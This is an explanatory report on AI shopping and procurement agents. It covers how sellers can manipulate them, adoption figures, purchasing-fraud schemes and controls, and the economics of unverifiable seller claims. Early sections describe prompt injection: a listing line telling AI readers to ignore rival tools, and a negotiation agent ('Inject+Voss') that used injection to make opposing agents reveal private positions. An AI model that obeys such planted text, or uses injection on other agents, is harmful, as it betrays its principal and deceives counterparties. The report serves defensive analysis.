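# AI agents as purchasers: how sellers can manipulate them and which controls help

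## How AI agents buy, and where sellers can influence them

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (a system that reads and produces text) to pursue a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, running other programs or filling in forms. Companies have begun to connect agents to payment systems, and some agents now choose and pay for things with little or no human review. A buyer agent selects, orders or pays for goods or services on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Sellers can also use a seller agent, which writes product descriptions, negotiates or sells.

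Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, distinguishes buyer agents from chatbots that only talk about products by whether they can create or discharge an obligation. A simple script that can spend from a wallet may therefore qualify, while a very capable customer-service bot may not. The legal principal is still a person or an institution, and bears the loss from a bad purchase even if nobody reviewed it.

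Some agents buy groceries or televisions, and some help companies buy supplies. Others buy tools, which are programs or data services that an agent can call, sometimes for a fee. A tool purchase is a good first example because programs can handle the whole transaction, from search to delivery.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a market research firm gives a research agent $200 to spend and asks it to compile current prices and specifications for 5,000 household appliances. The agent doesn't have this data, so it searches a registry, a catalogue where agents find tools or services, and finds ten paid tools that seem to offer it. Each has a listing, which is the text, images and data a seller uses to present a product, tool or service.

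The purchase begins with a statement of the need, before any seller is involved, and that statement may be vague. A firm that asks for "current" prices may not have considered whether it means today's or this quarter's. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes a trial in which the card company Visa sent 22 consumer agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. These failures did not require any deception by sellers, but a seller can use its listing to exploit whatever the principal leaves unspecified. If the firm never said how old a price may be, a seller with stale data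 can steer the agent's attention to the number of brands the data covers.

When an agent searches a registry for tools, the seller controls its tool's name, category and description, and could list the same tool under several names. The registry's operator controls the ranking. The agent can confirm that a tool exists and responds, but it cannot easily find out what the search left out.

Then it compares the ten listings. The seller controls nearly everything on the page, including claims about coverage, accuracy, freshness and number of customers. The agent can do the price arithmetic, read the documentation, look for reviews elsewhere and ask for a free sample, though the seller picks the sample. Small changes in wording matter. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave a seller agent data on competitors' sales in a mock online shop and let it rewrite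 one product's description. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was buying. The study used 2025 models, and the size of the effect may have changed since.

Buying a tool at a posted price involves no negotiation. Where the parties do bargain, a seller who knows the firm's $200 limit has little reason to ask for less. The seller controls its opening price, its concessions and its messages. The agent can compare the offer with the other nine and try to withhold its budget. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One high performer, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection to get opposing agents to reveal their private positions. Prompt injection means planting text in material an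 agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

When the agent places an order, it agrees to specific terms. Suppose it picks a tool that charges two cents a record, so records for 5,000 appliances should cost $100. The seller usually writes the terms, including what counts as a record, whether failed requests are charged and whether the service renews automatically. The agent can check that the terms match the listing. It can also keep a copy of them, which is important because every later check compares something with that copy.

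At payment, the seller sets the amount and names the account to be paid, and it can often require payment before delivery. Some tools use x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource when requesting it, usually in a digital currency that tracks the dollar. The agent can verify that the amount and payee match the order and fall within its mandate, a signed record of what the principal has authorised it to buy. After paying, the agent gets a receipt, which shows only that money moved. Gong rightly treats delivery of the service as a separate matter that needs its own evidence.

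The agent can easily count the 5,000 rows and find empty fields, but to find wrong prices it has to compare rows with another source. Comparing all of them would amount to collecting the data again, which the firm paid to avoid, so the agent checks a random sample. If 10% of the prices are wrong, a sample of 20 rows has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong price (1 − 0.9²⁰). If 2% are wrong, the chance drops to 33%. A seller who fabricates a small part of a file will therefore often go undetected. Even when the agent finds a mismatch, it may be hard to tell a fabricated price from one that has changed since the data was collected.

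Next month the firm wants fresh data. The seller now controls whether the quality and price of the first delivery hold. The agent's own record of that purchase is the best evidence in the whole process, but it helps only if someone kept it and the agent consults it. Otherwise the agent starts again from the listing.

### Five things a seller can do

The seller of the appliance data could help itself in five ways, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

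| Conduct | In the appliance purchase | What would help the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading with true information | The listing opens with "covers 40 brands", which is true, and mentions quarterly updates in the last line | Criteria that the principal fixed before the search |
| Making false claims | The listing promises daily updates; the real interval is three months | An outside source for recent prices |
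| Planting instructions | A line in the documentation directs any AI reader to ignore the other nine tools | A barrier between text to weigh and commands to follow |
| Overcharging | The seller counts price and specification as separate records and bills $200 instead of $100 | The agreed terms and an independent count |
| Failing to deliver | The seller takes the money and returns an error, or a file of invented rows | A test of the file itself |

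Of these, only the planted instruction is plainly a security attack, meaning that an outsider makes a system do something its owner didn't authorise. The firm told its agent to compare ten tools, and the seller replaced that task with another. When a seller makes a false claim instead, the agent still compares the tools as asked and picks the one listed as having the freshest data, but the listing is untrue. This is ordinary deception, and software that scans listings for hidden commands won't flag it, because an honest seller could also write "updated daily".

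Overcharging and non-delivery are breaches of contract, or fraud if the seller intends them, and they can happen even when an agent follows its instructions perfectly. They become security problems if the seller also tampers with the payment, for instance by planting an instruction to approve a larger sum. Persuasion with true information is ordinary marketing, but it can still cost the principal money if the model gives a phrase more weight than the principal would have. A sentence such as "AI assistants should try this tool first" is hard to classify because it might be a slogan or a command, and a model could respond to it as either.

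A language model that reads seller-written text is exposed to all five. It processes the principal's request and the seller's words together, as text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to treat them differently, but training only makes this more likely, so planted commands sometimes work. Persuasion and false claims are even harder to shut out, because the seller's description is only useful if it can affect the choice. The exposure to overcharging and non-delivery comes later, through invoices, usage reports and status messages, which the seller also writes. An agent that closes the task after reading "delivery complete" has only the seller's claim that delivery happened.

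Human buyers face most of this too, but a seller who targets agents can also test a draft listing on the same model thousands of times in private and keep the wording that wins most often. This is more profitable when many buyers use the same agent, as many did by late 2026. Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September, placed 53% of the agent orders that the fraud-prevention company Forter saw in the week to November 29, according to its *Agentic BFCM* (2026).

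### How much agents buy on their own

Consumers use AI to shop much more than they let it pay. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and that 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, drew the same distinction in September 2026 (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't*, 2026).

The most useful measure of actual consumer buying by AI agents comes from the payment processor Stripe, which has taken a leading position in how shopping agents pay (Yang, *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*). Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to the New York Times. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compares that figure with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe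 handled over the same days a year earlier. The agents' share is about one dollar in 2,000. Stripe's total may miss many agent purchases. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, found in October that about 200 agents paid through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, but that OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet use Link for agent purchases. Even if the true figure were ten times as large, it would equal half a percent of the $40 billion.

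Growth, however, was very fast. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the long holiday weekend as in the previous year's peak season, but it did not publish the number of orders in either year. One would expect such a large multiple from a base near zero, and it is consistent with Stripe's small total. Forter carefully distinguishes agent orders, which the agent itself placed, from AI-referred traffic, which consists of people who clicked through from an assistant, and AI-influenced sales, which include any purchase in which AI played a part. The larger figures in circulation are often for AI-influenced sales, such as the $12 billion in extra sales that Amazon's shopping assistant "supported" in a year, which Wahba cites from the consultancy Kearney.

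Forecasts overestimated how much shoppers would use agents. Allouah and colleagues cite a survey by the software company Salesforce in which 75% of retailers said AI agents would be essential by 2026. Days before the holiday, Hale (2026), in *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen*, expected agents to play a bigger role than ever. Their role did grow, but it was still tiny.

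Traffic figures from security vendors need more caution than payment figures because these companies sell protection against automated visitors, each counts only its own customers' sites, and a visit is not a purchase. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reports that Cheq, which verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days, but from a small base. Estimates of Muse's share of agent traffic ranged from 33% to 72%, a spread that Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, attributes to different periods and methods. Rijo's most informative figures cover what agents did on sites that the firm HUMAN Security protects. In October, 85% of agent requests there went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached checkout. Checkout requests roughly doubled that month, but total agent traffic grew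 2.6 times, so the share that reached checkout must have fallen.

Evidence on company purchasing comes mostly from surveys, and estimates of adoption depend on what counts as deployment. The Hackett Group's *2026 Procurement Agenda and Key Issues Study Results* (2025) found that 56% of procurement organisations had deployed agentic AI, including pilots. In other research on AI in procurement, The Hackett Group found that only 12% reported large-scale implementation, and that current use was concentrated in contract management, market intelligence and spending analysis, where AI supports a human decision. However, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators that conclude binding deals with suppliers, according to PYMNTS. The consultancy Deloitte forecasts a move toward direct agent-to-agent transactions, calling the trajectory "clear", but describes today's business market as unevenly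 prepared.

Rules on human approval seem to lag behind the software. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 213 procurement executives, conducted in March and April 2026 at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Only 18% had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve, the lowest score among seven kinds of preparation. Many of the other companies may have no agent that can place an order, so the survey does not show that 82% let agents spend money unsupervised.

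These surveys barely cover agents that pay for tools, like the one with the $200 budget. Gong points to working payment protocols and to semi-autonomous systems already embedded in financial firms, and expects agents to gain authority step by step within set limits. This argument is about how agent purchasing will develop. Payment records are better evidence of its volume, because x402 payments usually settle on public ledgers, where outsiders can count them.

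## What fraud against human buyers shows about schemes and controls

Investigators have catalogued the schemes dishonest sellers use to cheat organisations, and accountants have built controls against them. Their work on fraud against human buyers is a good guide to much of what buyer agents will face. Three bodies publish typologies of purchasing fraud, and each classifies it differently.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, studies occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) divides such fraud into corruption, theft or misuse of assets, and false financial statements. Kickbacks, rigged bids and hidden interests in a supplier count as corruption, while false invoices count as misuse of assets. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income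 countries, covers secret agreements among sellers in its *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025). The World Bank, which can bar companies from contracts it finances, divides misconduct into corruption, fraud, collusion, coercion and obstruction. Its definition of fraud includes reckless misstatements as well as deliberate ones, so it could apply to a seller whose AI-written listing made promises that nobody had checked.

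For buyer agents, it is useful to distinguish schemes that need a corrupt insider, meaning someone on the buyer's side who knowingly helps, from schemes that only need the buyer to believe something false. Most insider schemes remain possible in another form when the buyer is an agent, even though an agent has no use for a bribe.

| Stage | Scheme | What it needs | Equivalent with a buyer agent |
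|---|---|---|---|
| Before the award | Specifications tailored to one seller | Usually an insider or a consultant with ties to the seller, though a buyer can copy a seller's wording innocently | The agent takes its criteria from a seller's listing |
| Before the award | Cover bids, which sellers submit in order to lose | A deceived buyer | One seller lists a tool under several names, with overpriced decoys |
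| Before the award | Agreements to stay out, take turns or divide customers | A deceived buyer | Seller agents withhold offers or divide buyers among themselves |
| At the award | Kickbacks | An insider | A seller pays the agent's provider for placement |
| At the award | Hidden interest in a supplier | An insider | The provider steers orders to a business it profits from |
| After the award | Invoices for things nobody ordered or received | Either | The seller bills for calls the agent never made |
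| After the award | Payment diverted to an impostor | A deceived buyer | A message replaces the seller's account with another |
| After the award | Short delivery | A deceived buyer, if nobody counts | The seller bills missing rows or failed requests as complete |
| After the award | Inferior substitutes | A deceived buyer, if nobody tests | The seller supplies old data as new, or a cheap model under a better one's name |

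### Before the award

An official who wants a particular supplier to win can write requirements that only this supplier meets. The OECD advises purchasers to describe the result they need instead of a brand or a method, and to have someone independent check the specification before publication. Purchasers should also look for ties between bidders and any consultant who helps with the drafting. The OECD also warns that collusion can bias the market research behind a specification, and this warning applies almost unchanged to buyer agents. An agent with a vague request may read several listings to learn what a good product looks like, which lets sellers influence its criteria even if nobody is corrupt.

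Bid rigging takes four common forms. In cover bidding, some companies submit bids that are too high or contain unacceptable terms, so that the chosen winner appears to have beaten real competitors. In bid suppression, some companies don't bid or withdraw their bids. In bid rotation, the companies take turns winning, and in market allocation they divide up customers, regions or products. The OECD describes several ways to reward the losers for cooperating: later contracts, subcontracts from the winner, cash, or payment through invoices for work that nobody did. A corrupt official can make a cartel more stable but isn't necessary.

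The same guidelines list market conditions that make these agreements easier, including few sellers, few new entrants, near-identical products, predictable repeat purchases and a strong focus on price. Markets where agents buy data or tool calls probably often meet the last three conditions. But publishing a new tool costs little, and a cartel is hard to sustain if any outsider can undercut it. The low cost does help a seller who works alone, because it can publish several tools that appear to compete instead of recruiting other sellers.

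Requiring a minimum number of bids can do little to prevent fraud. Brazil's procurement law required at least three bids from different suppliers for a valid tender. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (Muço, 2025) describes an audit in Alvarães, Amazonas, where the municipality asked for bids to supply cleaning products and received three bids for food. They had the same layout and mistakes, and differed mainly in their fonts and prices. In Afonso Cunha, Maranhão, auditors could not find any of the three firms that had supposedly bid on another contract, including the winner. The municipality had paid the first instalment before it formalised the bidding.

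A buyer agent would probably notice food in a bid for cleaning products, since it can read every document with little effort. But it may miss that three competent listings have the same owner. A seller with a language model can easily vary the layout, tone and mistakes, so the clues that exposed the Alvarães bids should become rarer. Ownership records are better evidence, and the OECD's checklist includes requiring bidders to disclose who ultimately owns them and any relevant ties to other companies.

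A well-made cover bid looks like any other losing bid, so collusion is easier to detect across repeated tenders than in a single one. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) studied 200,065 contracts that district offices of the Philippine public works department awarded between 2017 and 2025. For pairs of bidders that had met at least three times, it compared each bidder's wins with the number expected if every bidder in a tender had an equal chance. If two firms meet in ten tenders with four bidders each, for example, a given firm should win two or three by luck, and the chance that it wins nine or more is about 3 in 100,000.

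After correcting for the number of pairs they tested, Villamil and Kertész found 8,728 such lopsided relationships in 407 of 564 local markets. They caution that this can't establish collusion, because a firm with lower costs would also keep beating the same rivals. Official investigations give the method some support. Authorities had referred three offices for bid rigging, and two of them were among the twelve offices with the largest share of tenders involving suspicious relationships in 2023–2025.

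An agent that starts each purchase with no record of earlier ones can't run this kind of test. A registry operator could, because it sees many agents' purchases, but it would have to record the losing offers as well as the winning one.

### At the award

A kickback is a payment from a seller to someone on the buyer's side in return for business. It works because the insider has authority to choose the seller, and purchasing staff have a lot of that authority. In the ACFE's study, 83% of purchasing department cases involved corruption, the highest share among the eight departments compared. More than half of the cases in the OECD's report on foreign bribery involved the award of public contracts.

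An agent can't spend a bribe, but the company that provides it can take money from sellers. Payment to the provider for placement is the nearest equivalent of a kickback, because the provider shapes the choice and then profits from a particular answer. The payment is advertising if the provider labels the placement and the principal knowingly accepts it, and researchers have tested how models handle such sponsored recommendations. If the provider conceals the payment, the principal is in much the same position as an employer whose purchasing manager has a secret deal with a supplier.

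The agent's provider may also own a shop, a payment service or a rival tool. An employee with a secret stake in a supplier has a similar conflict of interest, and the usual remedy is to have the employee disclose the stake and then let someone else make the decision. A principal can't easily do that when one provider supplies the whole agent, but it can give some purchases to a competitor's agent and compare the choices.

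In the ACFE's study, 84% of fraud perpetrators showed at least one of 20 behavioural warning signs. The most common was living beyond their means, at 39%. In corruption cases, 29% had an unusually close association with a vendor or customer. Investigators reported these signs after they knew who was guilty, which probably makes the signs look more telling than they were. An AI agent shows nothing comparable, such as living beyond its means or refusing to take holidays, so the evidence has to come from its choices and its provider's accounts.

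Prompt injection blurs the distinction between a corrupt insider and a deceived buyer. If a seller's planted instruction works, the seller gains something like an insider with access to the budget and the power to place orders. The seller doesn't have to approach an employee who might refuse or report the offer, and can try the same text on every agent that visits.

### After the award

Many false invoices come from inside the company that pays them. In what the ACFE calls a billing scheme, an employee might set up a shell company and approve its invoices for services that nobody performed. The employee might also inflate a real supplier's invoice or charge personal purchases to the employer. An outsider can try something similar by sending a plausible invoice to a busy accounts department. When an agent pays by usage, the seller can inflate the bill if the seller's own meter is the only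 record of how much the agent used.

Short delivery and inferior substitution can also involve a bribed employee, who might sign for 100 boxes when 90 arrive. If nobody counts the boxes, the seller doesn't need to bribe anyone. As with the appliance data, an agent can catch short delivery by counting, but counting doesn't reveal substitution because the quantity is correct. A builder who orders high-grade cement has to test a sample to check the grade. An agent that pays for answers from an expensive AI model may not be able to tell from a few answers whether a cheaper model wrote them.

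### Separation of duties

The main organisational defence against insiders is to prevent one person from controlling a whole transaction. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, makes this part of its internal control standards for federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, includes it in its catalogue of security controls, where organisations must also set people's access rights in computer systems to match the division. In a purchase, there are four duties to keep apart:

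- Authorising means deciding to buy a particular thing from a particular supplier on stated terms.
- Holding assets means having control over money or goods, for example by releasing payments or taking deliveries.
- Recording means entering orders, receipts and invoices in the accounts.
- Reconciling means comparing those entries with each other and with outside evidence, such as a bank statement.

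An employee with all four duties can invent a supplier, approve its invoice, pay it and record the payment as office supplies. If a colleague releases payments and another reconciles the bank statement, the employee has to recruit or fool them. Recruiting them is risky because anyone who refuses can report the scheme. Fooling them requires false documents that pass an independent check.

Dividing duties also helps against outside sellers if each person works from different evidence. A warehouse clerk who has not seen the invoice has to write down what arrived. If the clerk copies the quantity from the seller's paperwork, the organisation pays for a second person but gets no independent check on the delivery.

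Small organisations often lack the staff to divide these duties, and the GAO's standards allow other controls, such as closer review by managers, where a full division isn't practical. In the ACFE's data, billing schemes appeared in 28% of cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and in 18% at larger ones. For check and payment tampering, which includes diverting an outgoing payment, the figures were 18% and 8%. The ACFE gives missing controls as one of several possible explanations for these differences. A buyer agent that selects the supplier, controls the wallet and writes the only log of its purchases holds all four duties, like the sole bookkeeper of a small firm.

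### The three-way match

Accounts departments apply the same reasoning to documents. In a three-way match, they compare the order, the record of receipt and the invoice before paying. The match is an example of a broader principle in the GAO's standards, that managers should regularly compare records with the things they describe.

Suppose the market research firm orders 5,000 appliance records at two cents each, for $100. Its own check of the delivered file finds 4,600 complete rows, but the seller invoices for 5,000. The invoice matches the order but not the receipt, so the firm withholds $8 or asks for the missing rows. If the seller had billed three cents a record, the invoice would not have matched the order. An invoice from a company with no order would have failed immediately.

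The match misses several kinds of fraud. It can't show whether the price in the order was too high, whether the firm needed the data, or whether the buyer chose the seller honestly. It usually compares quantities, so 4,600 rows of invented prices may count as 4,600 rows received. If the record of receipt is only the seller's status message, the match compares the seller's invoice with another statement from the seller.

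### The Rimasauskas fraud

Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas obtained more than $120 million from two technology companies by posing as a supplier, according to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. He registered a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer that regularly did multimillion-dollar business with both victims, and opened accounts for it at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees of the victims then received emails that seemed to come from the manufacturer's staff and told them to send money they owed the manufacturer to the new accounts. They did, and Rimasauskas quickly moved the money to banks elsewhere, including Slovakia and Hong Kong.

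*Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam* (Roberts, 2017) identified the two companies as the victims and Quanta Computer of Taiwan as the manufacturer. A person familiar with the case said Google lost about $23 million in 2013 and Facebook about $98 million in 2015, according to BloombergQuint's *Scammer Gets Five Years for $120 Million Theft From Facebook and Google*. Both companies said they had recovered most of the money.

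People usually describe this as a fake-invoice fraud, but accounts differ on what the invoices were for, and the difference matters a lot for the three-way match. Roberts, writing before the guilty plea, describes forged invoices that persuaded the companies' accounts staff to pay for computer supplies. At sentencing, prosecutors said that the companies really owed the money for legitimate goods and services, and that forged invoices, contracts and letters went to banks to justify the large transfers. Their version is probably more reliable because it draws on the indictment to which Rimasauskas pleaded guilty.

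If the debts were real, the invoices would have passed the match, because the companies would have ordered and received the hardware and the amounts would have been right. None of the three documents has to show who owns a bank account. If some of the invoices were for goods that nobody had ordered or received, a match would have stopped those payments.

Separation of duties would not have been enough either. Neither account mentions a corrupt insider, and honest employees in purchasing, receiving and accounting could all have done their jobs correctly while the money went to Latvia. A second approver helps only if they seek different evidence, because someone who rereads the same convincing email will probably approve the payment too.

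Comparing the name on the bank account with the supplier's name would also have failed, since Rimasauskas had chosen an identical one. Checking the supplier's registration number and country would have been more promising, because a Taiwanese manufacturer that suddenly wants payment in Latvia or Cyprus should prompt questions. The most direct check would have been to call the manufacturer on a number the companies already had on file. The manufacturer would presumably have said that it had not changed its bank details. If someone had skipped the call, making a small first payment and confirming it through the same known contact would have limited the loss.

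Reconciliation could have caught the fraud later, because the manufacturer's own statements would have shown unpaid bills that its customers believed they had settled. This would have been too late to stop the first transfer, but it could have prevented others.

A buyer agent has the same weakness whenever it takes both the invoice and the account to pay from one message. It may compare the order, the delivered file and the invoice correctly and still pay an impostor. The agent has to get the payee's details from a source that the sender of the invoice can't change.

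### The ACFE's 2026 study

The best-known data on fraud inside organisations come from the ACFE's survey of certified fraud examiners. Between July and September 2025, the ACFE asked each respondent to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. The 2,402 usable responses, out of 10,276, covered 143 countries and territories. The United States and Canada accounted for 43% of cases.

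Losses totaled more than $3.4 billion. The median loss was $104,000, and the median case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The mean loss was $1,457,000, about 14 times the median, because a few losses were very large. Unlike Google and Facebook, 56% of the victims recovered nothing.

| Scheme | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption, including kickbacks and bid rigging | 45% | $150,000 | 12 months |
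| Theft or misuse of assets other than cash | 23% | $75,000 | 12 months |
| Billing schemes | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months |
| Check and payment tampering | 10% | $114,000 | 13 months |
| Financial statement fraud | 6% | $1,000,000 | 24 months |

Many cases involve more than one scheme, so the shares overlap. Only part of each category concerns purchasing. Corruption and billing schemes are closest to the frauds a buyer would face, and both typically ran for a year or more.

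Losses were much smaller when fraud was detected early. The median was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. But how long a fraud lasts may be a poor guide to losses when the buyer is an agent, because an agent could pay the same dishonest seller thousands of times in a day, while an employee might approve one false invoice a month. The number of payments an agent makes between checks is probably a better measure of its exposure.

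The ACFE also asked which of 18 controls each victim had. For every control, the median loss was lower at organisations that had it, by 37% on average. The difference was largest for management review, with a median loss of $84,000 where it was present and $186,000 where it was absent. For proactive data monitoring the figures were $70,000 and $150,000, and for surprise audits $74,000 and $149,000. Frauds also lasted 8 months at organisations with surprise audits, compared with 16 months at those without.

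These differences don't show how much each control would save. Victims with a code of conduct had a 50% lower median loss, the same difference as for surprise audits, but a document seems unlikely to prevent as much loss as an unannounced inspection. Organisations without a code probably lack many other controls too, since 95% of larger victims had one, compared with only 57% of those with fewer than 100 employees. The ACFE compares losses for one control at a time, although organisations tend to adopt several together.

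The sample also consists entirely of frauds that somebody detected and solved, so it omits any fraud that a control prevented. Better monitoring may uncover small frauds that other organisations never notice, which would lower the median loss among monitored victims even if monitoring did not reduce losses. Because each examiner described their largest case, ordinary frauds are probably smaller than these figures suggest.

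The study gives no direct estimate of the effect of separation of duties, because it isn't among the 18 controls and appears only in the ACFE's prevention checklist. Some indirect evidence comes from the examiners, who named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases and the overriding of existing controls in another 19%. The case for separating duties therefore rests more on the logic of the control and on long practice than on measured savings.

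The definition of occupational fraud also excludes attacks by outsiders acting alone. Rimasauskas did not work for Google or Facebook, so his fraud would not have counted, although it was over a thousand times larger than the median case. Many of the sellers a buyer agent deals with will also be outsiders, so the ACFE's loss figures can't be used to estimate how much money they would take.

The most common way of detecting these frauds is also a poor fit for unattended software. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. An agent that buys alone has no colleagues to question a new supplier. Customers provided 21% of tips and vendors 11%, so giving sellers who lose a sale a way to complain might make up for a few of the missing employee tips.

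Collusion is the main limit on divided duties. Two or more people took part in 49% of the ACFE's cases. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more, although schemes in all three groups lasted a median of 12 months. The ACFE suggests that larger groups may steal more because they can get around controls together, but large thefts may also need more people. Vendors took part in 29% of the collusive cases. A vendor with accomplices in purchasing and receiving can make all three documents in a three-way match agree.

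People who collude have to find each other, agree on how to split the proceeds and trust each other to keep quiet. Two agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake without any of this, because a false listing that persuades the agent choosing a supplier may well persuade the one reviewing the choice.

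## What economic theory predicts when buyers cannot check sellers' claims

A seller can cheat an agent simply by describing a bad product as a good one, without joining a cartel or forging an invoice. Economists have studied since 1970 what happens to a market when buyers can't tell good products from bad, and one example can illustrate their main results.

Suppose a tool that works is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $6 to supply. A useless tool, which returns plausible but invented data, is worth nothing and costs $1 to supply. Each sale of a working tool creates $4 of value for the buyer and seller to share, while each sale of a useless one wastes $1.

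### How bad tools drive out good ones

Suppose a working tool is worth $10 to buyers and costs $6 to supply, while a useless one is worth nothing and costs $1. If buyers know what share of the tools work but not which ones, they will pay at most that share of $10. When 70% work, they will pay up to $7, so a seller earns up to $1 on a working tool and up to $6 on a useless one. When fewer than 60% work, buyers won't pay the $6 needed to supply a working tool, so honest sellers leave. Only useless tools remain, and the market closes once buyers realise this. Even a market that starts at 70% may not stay there, because at any given price a seller earns $5 more by supplying a useless tool.

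*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates this process with used cars, the bad ones being "lemons" in American slang. In its numerical example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality below 1. These cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth an average of 0.75 to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. The same happens at any other price, because the cars on offer are worth on average at most three quarters of the price to buyers. No cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

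Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it destroys as well as the money cheated buyers lose. Buyers also spend effort on checking. He mentions that sellers in Indian bazaars added stones of the same colour and shape to rice, so housewives had to pick through it by hand. An agent that buys a data file with some invented rows similarly has to find them.

The market closes only if buyers estimate q, the share of tools that work, realistically. An agent that believes 80% of tools work, when only half do, may pay $8 for something worth $5 on average. At that price, both honest and dishonest sellers can stay in business, and the agent's principal pays them both.

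### Claims that cost nothing

The obvious response for an honest seller is to write "this tool works" in its listing. Economists call such a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the buyer can't verify it. A cheat gains from the same sentence, so both kinds of seller write it. A buyer who understands this ignores the claim and still pays at most 10q. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains, talk is always uninformative in equilibrium when the receiver has just two options, such as buying or not buying, and the sender always wants the same one. (An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.)

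Claims that cannot be checked can still convey some information when the two sides' interests partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the better-informed side then reports only a broad category, and that its reports are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose an agent needs between 0 and 10,000 records, with every number equally likely, and only the seller knows how many. The seller wants the agent to buy exactly 1,000 more than it needs, because badly oversold customers ask for refunds. If the agent trusted exact figures, the seller would add 1,000 to each one. The seller can still credibly say whether the need is above or below 3,000. If buying too much and too little are equally bad, the agent then orders the middle of the stated range, which is 1,500 or 6,500. When the need is exactly 3,000, the seller wants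 an order of 4,000, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers the small order when the need is lower and the large order when the need is higher. If the seller wanted to oversell by 2,500 or more, it couldn't credibly tell the agent anything about the need.

Many sellers only want to make the sale. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies a sender, such as a seller, whose preferences are known to the other side and don't depend on the facts. Every message such a seller uses must earn it the same amount, because otherwise it would always send the most profitable one. As a result, the seller can't say anything useful to a buyer who is only deciding whether to buy a single product. But a seller with several products can credibly name the best one.

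For example, a seller might have two genuine tools, A and B, exactly one of which suits the agent's task. Each costs $7.50 and the right one is worth $10, so the agent buys only if it is at least 75% sure. Without advice, it is 50% sure of each and buys neither. If the seller earns the same from both tools, it has no reason to name the wrong one, and the agent can follow the seller's advice.

A seller that earns twice as much from product B as from product A would always recommend B to a trusting agent. Lipnowski and Ravid solve a similar case, in which a think tank advises a lawmaker. With their numbers, the seller recommends B whenever B is the right choice and also in a third of the cases where A is. Its advice to buy B is then correct 75% of the time. The agent follows that advice only half the time, so the seller earns the same on average from either recommendation.

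Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, found that experts with known motives can credibly compare a product's qualities, for instance by saying that a data set is stronger on coverage than on freshness. But these results rely on the buyer knowing what the seller wants. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, shows that persuasion is generally impossible if the seller's preferences also vary slightly for private reasons and are unrelated to the buyer's. An agent rarely knows a seller's profit margins, so it should probably put less trust in advice about which product to buy than the model with known motives suggests.

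### Facts that a buyer can verify

Claims become much more useful when a seller can stay silent but can't get away with lying. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that may hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer can infer exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer can infer that a box with no label contains no apples. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the true number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again.

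In the tool market, if sellers could prove for free that a tool works, every honest seller would do so. Buyers would then assume that any tool without proof is useless, and honest trade would continue no matter how many sellers were cheats.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result, but only if the buyer can detect when a seller is withholding something. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported.

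A seller can withhold bad results from an agent, even though the agent can read far more than a human shopper. Suppose a seller tries its tool on 20 tasks and publishes only five successes. A tool that fails half the time has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least five times in 20 tries. The agent can therefore learn almost nothing from the five results, although they are true, unless it knows about the other 15.

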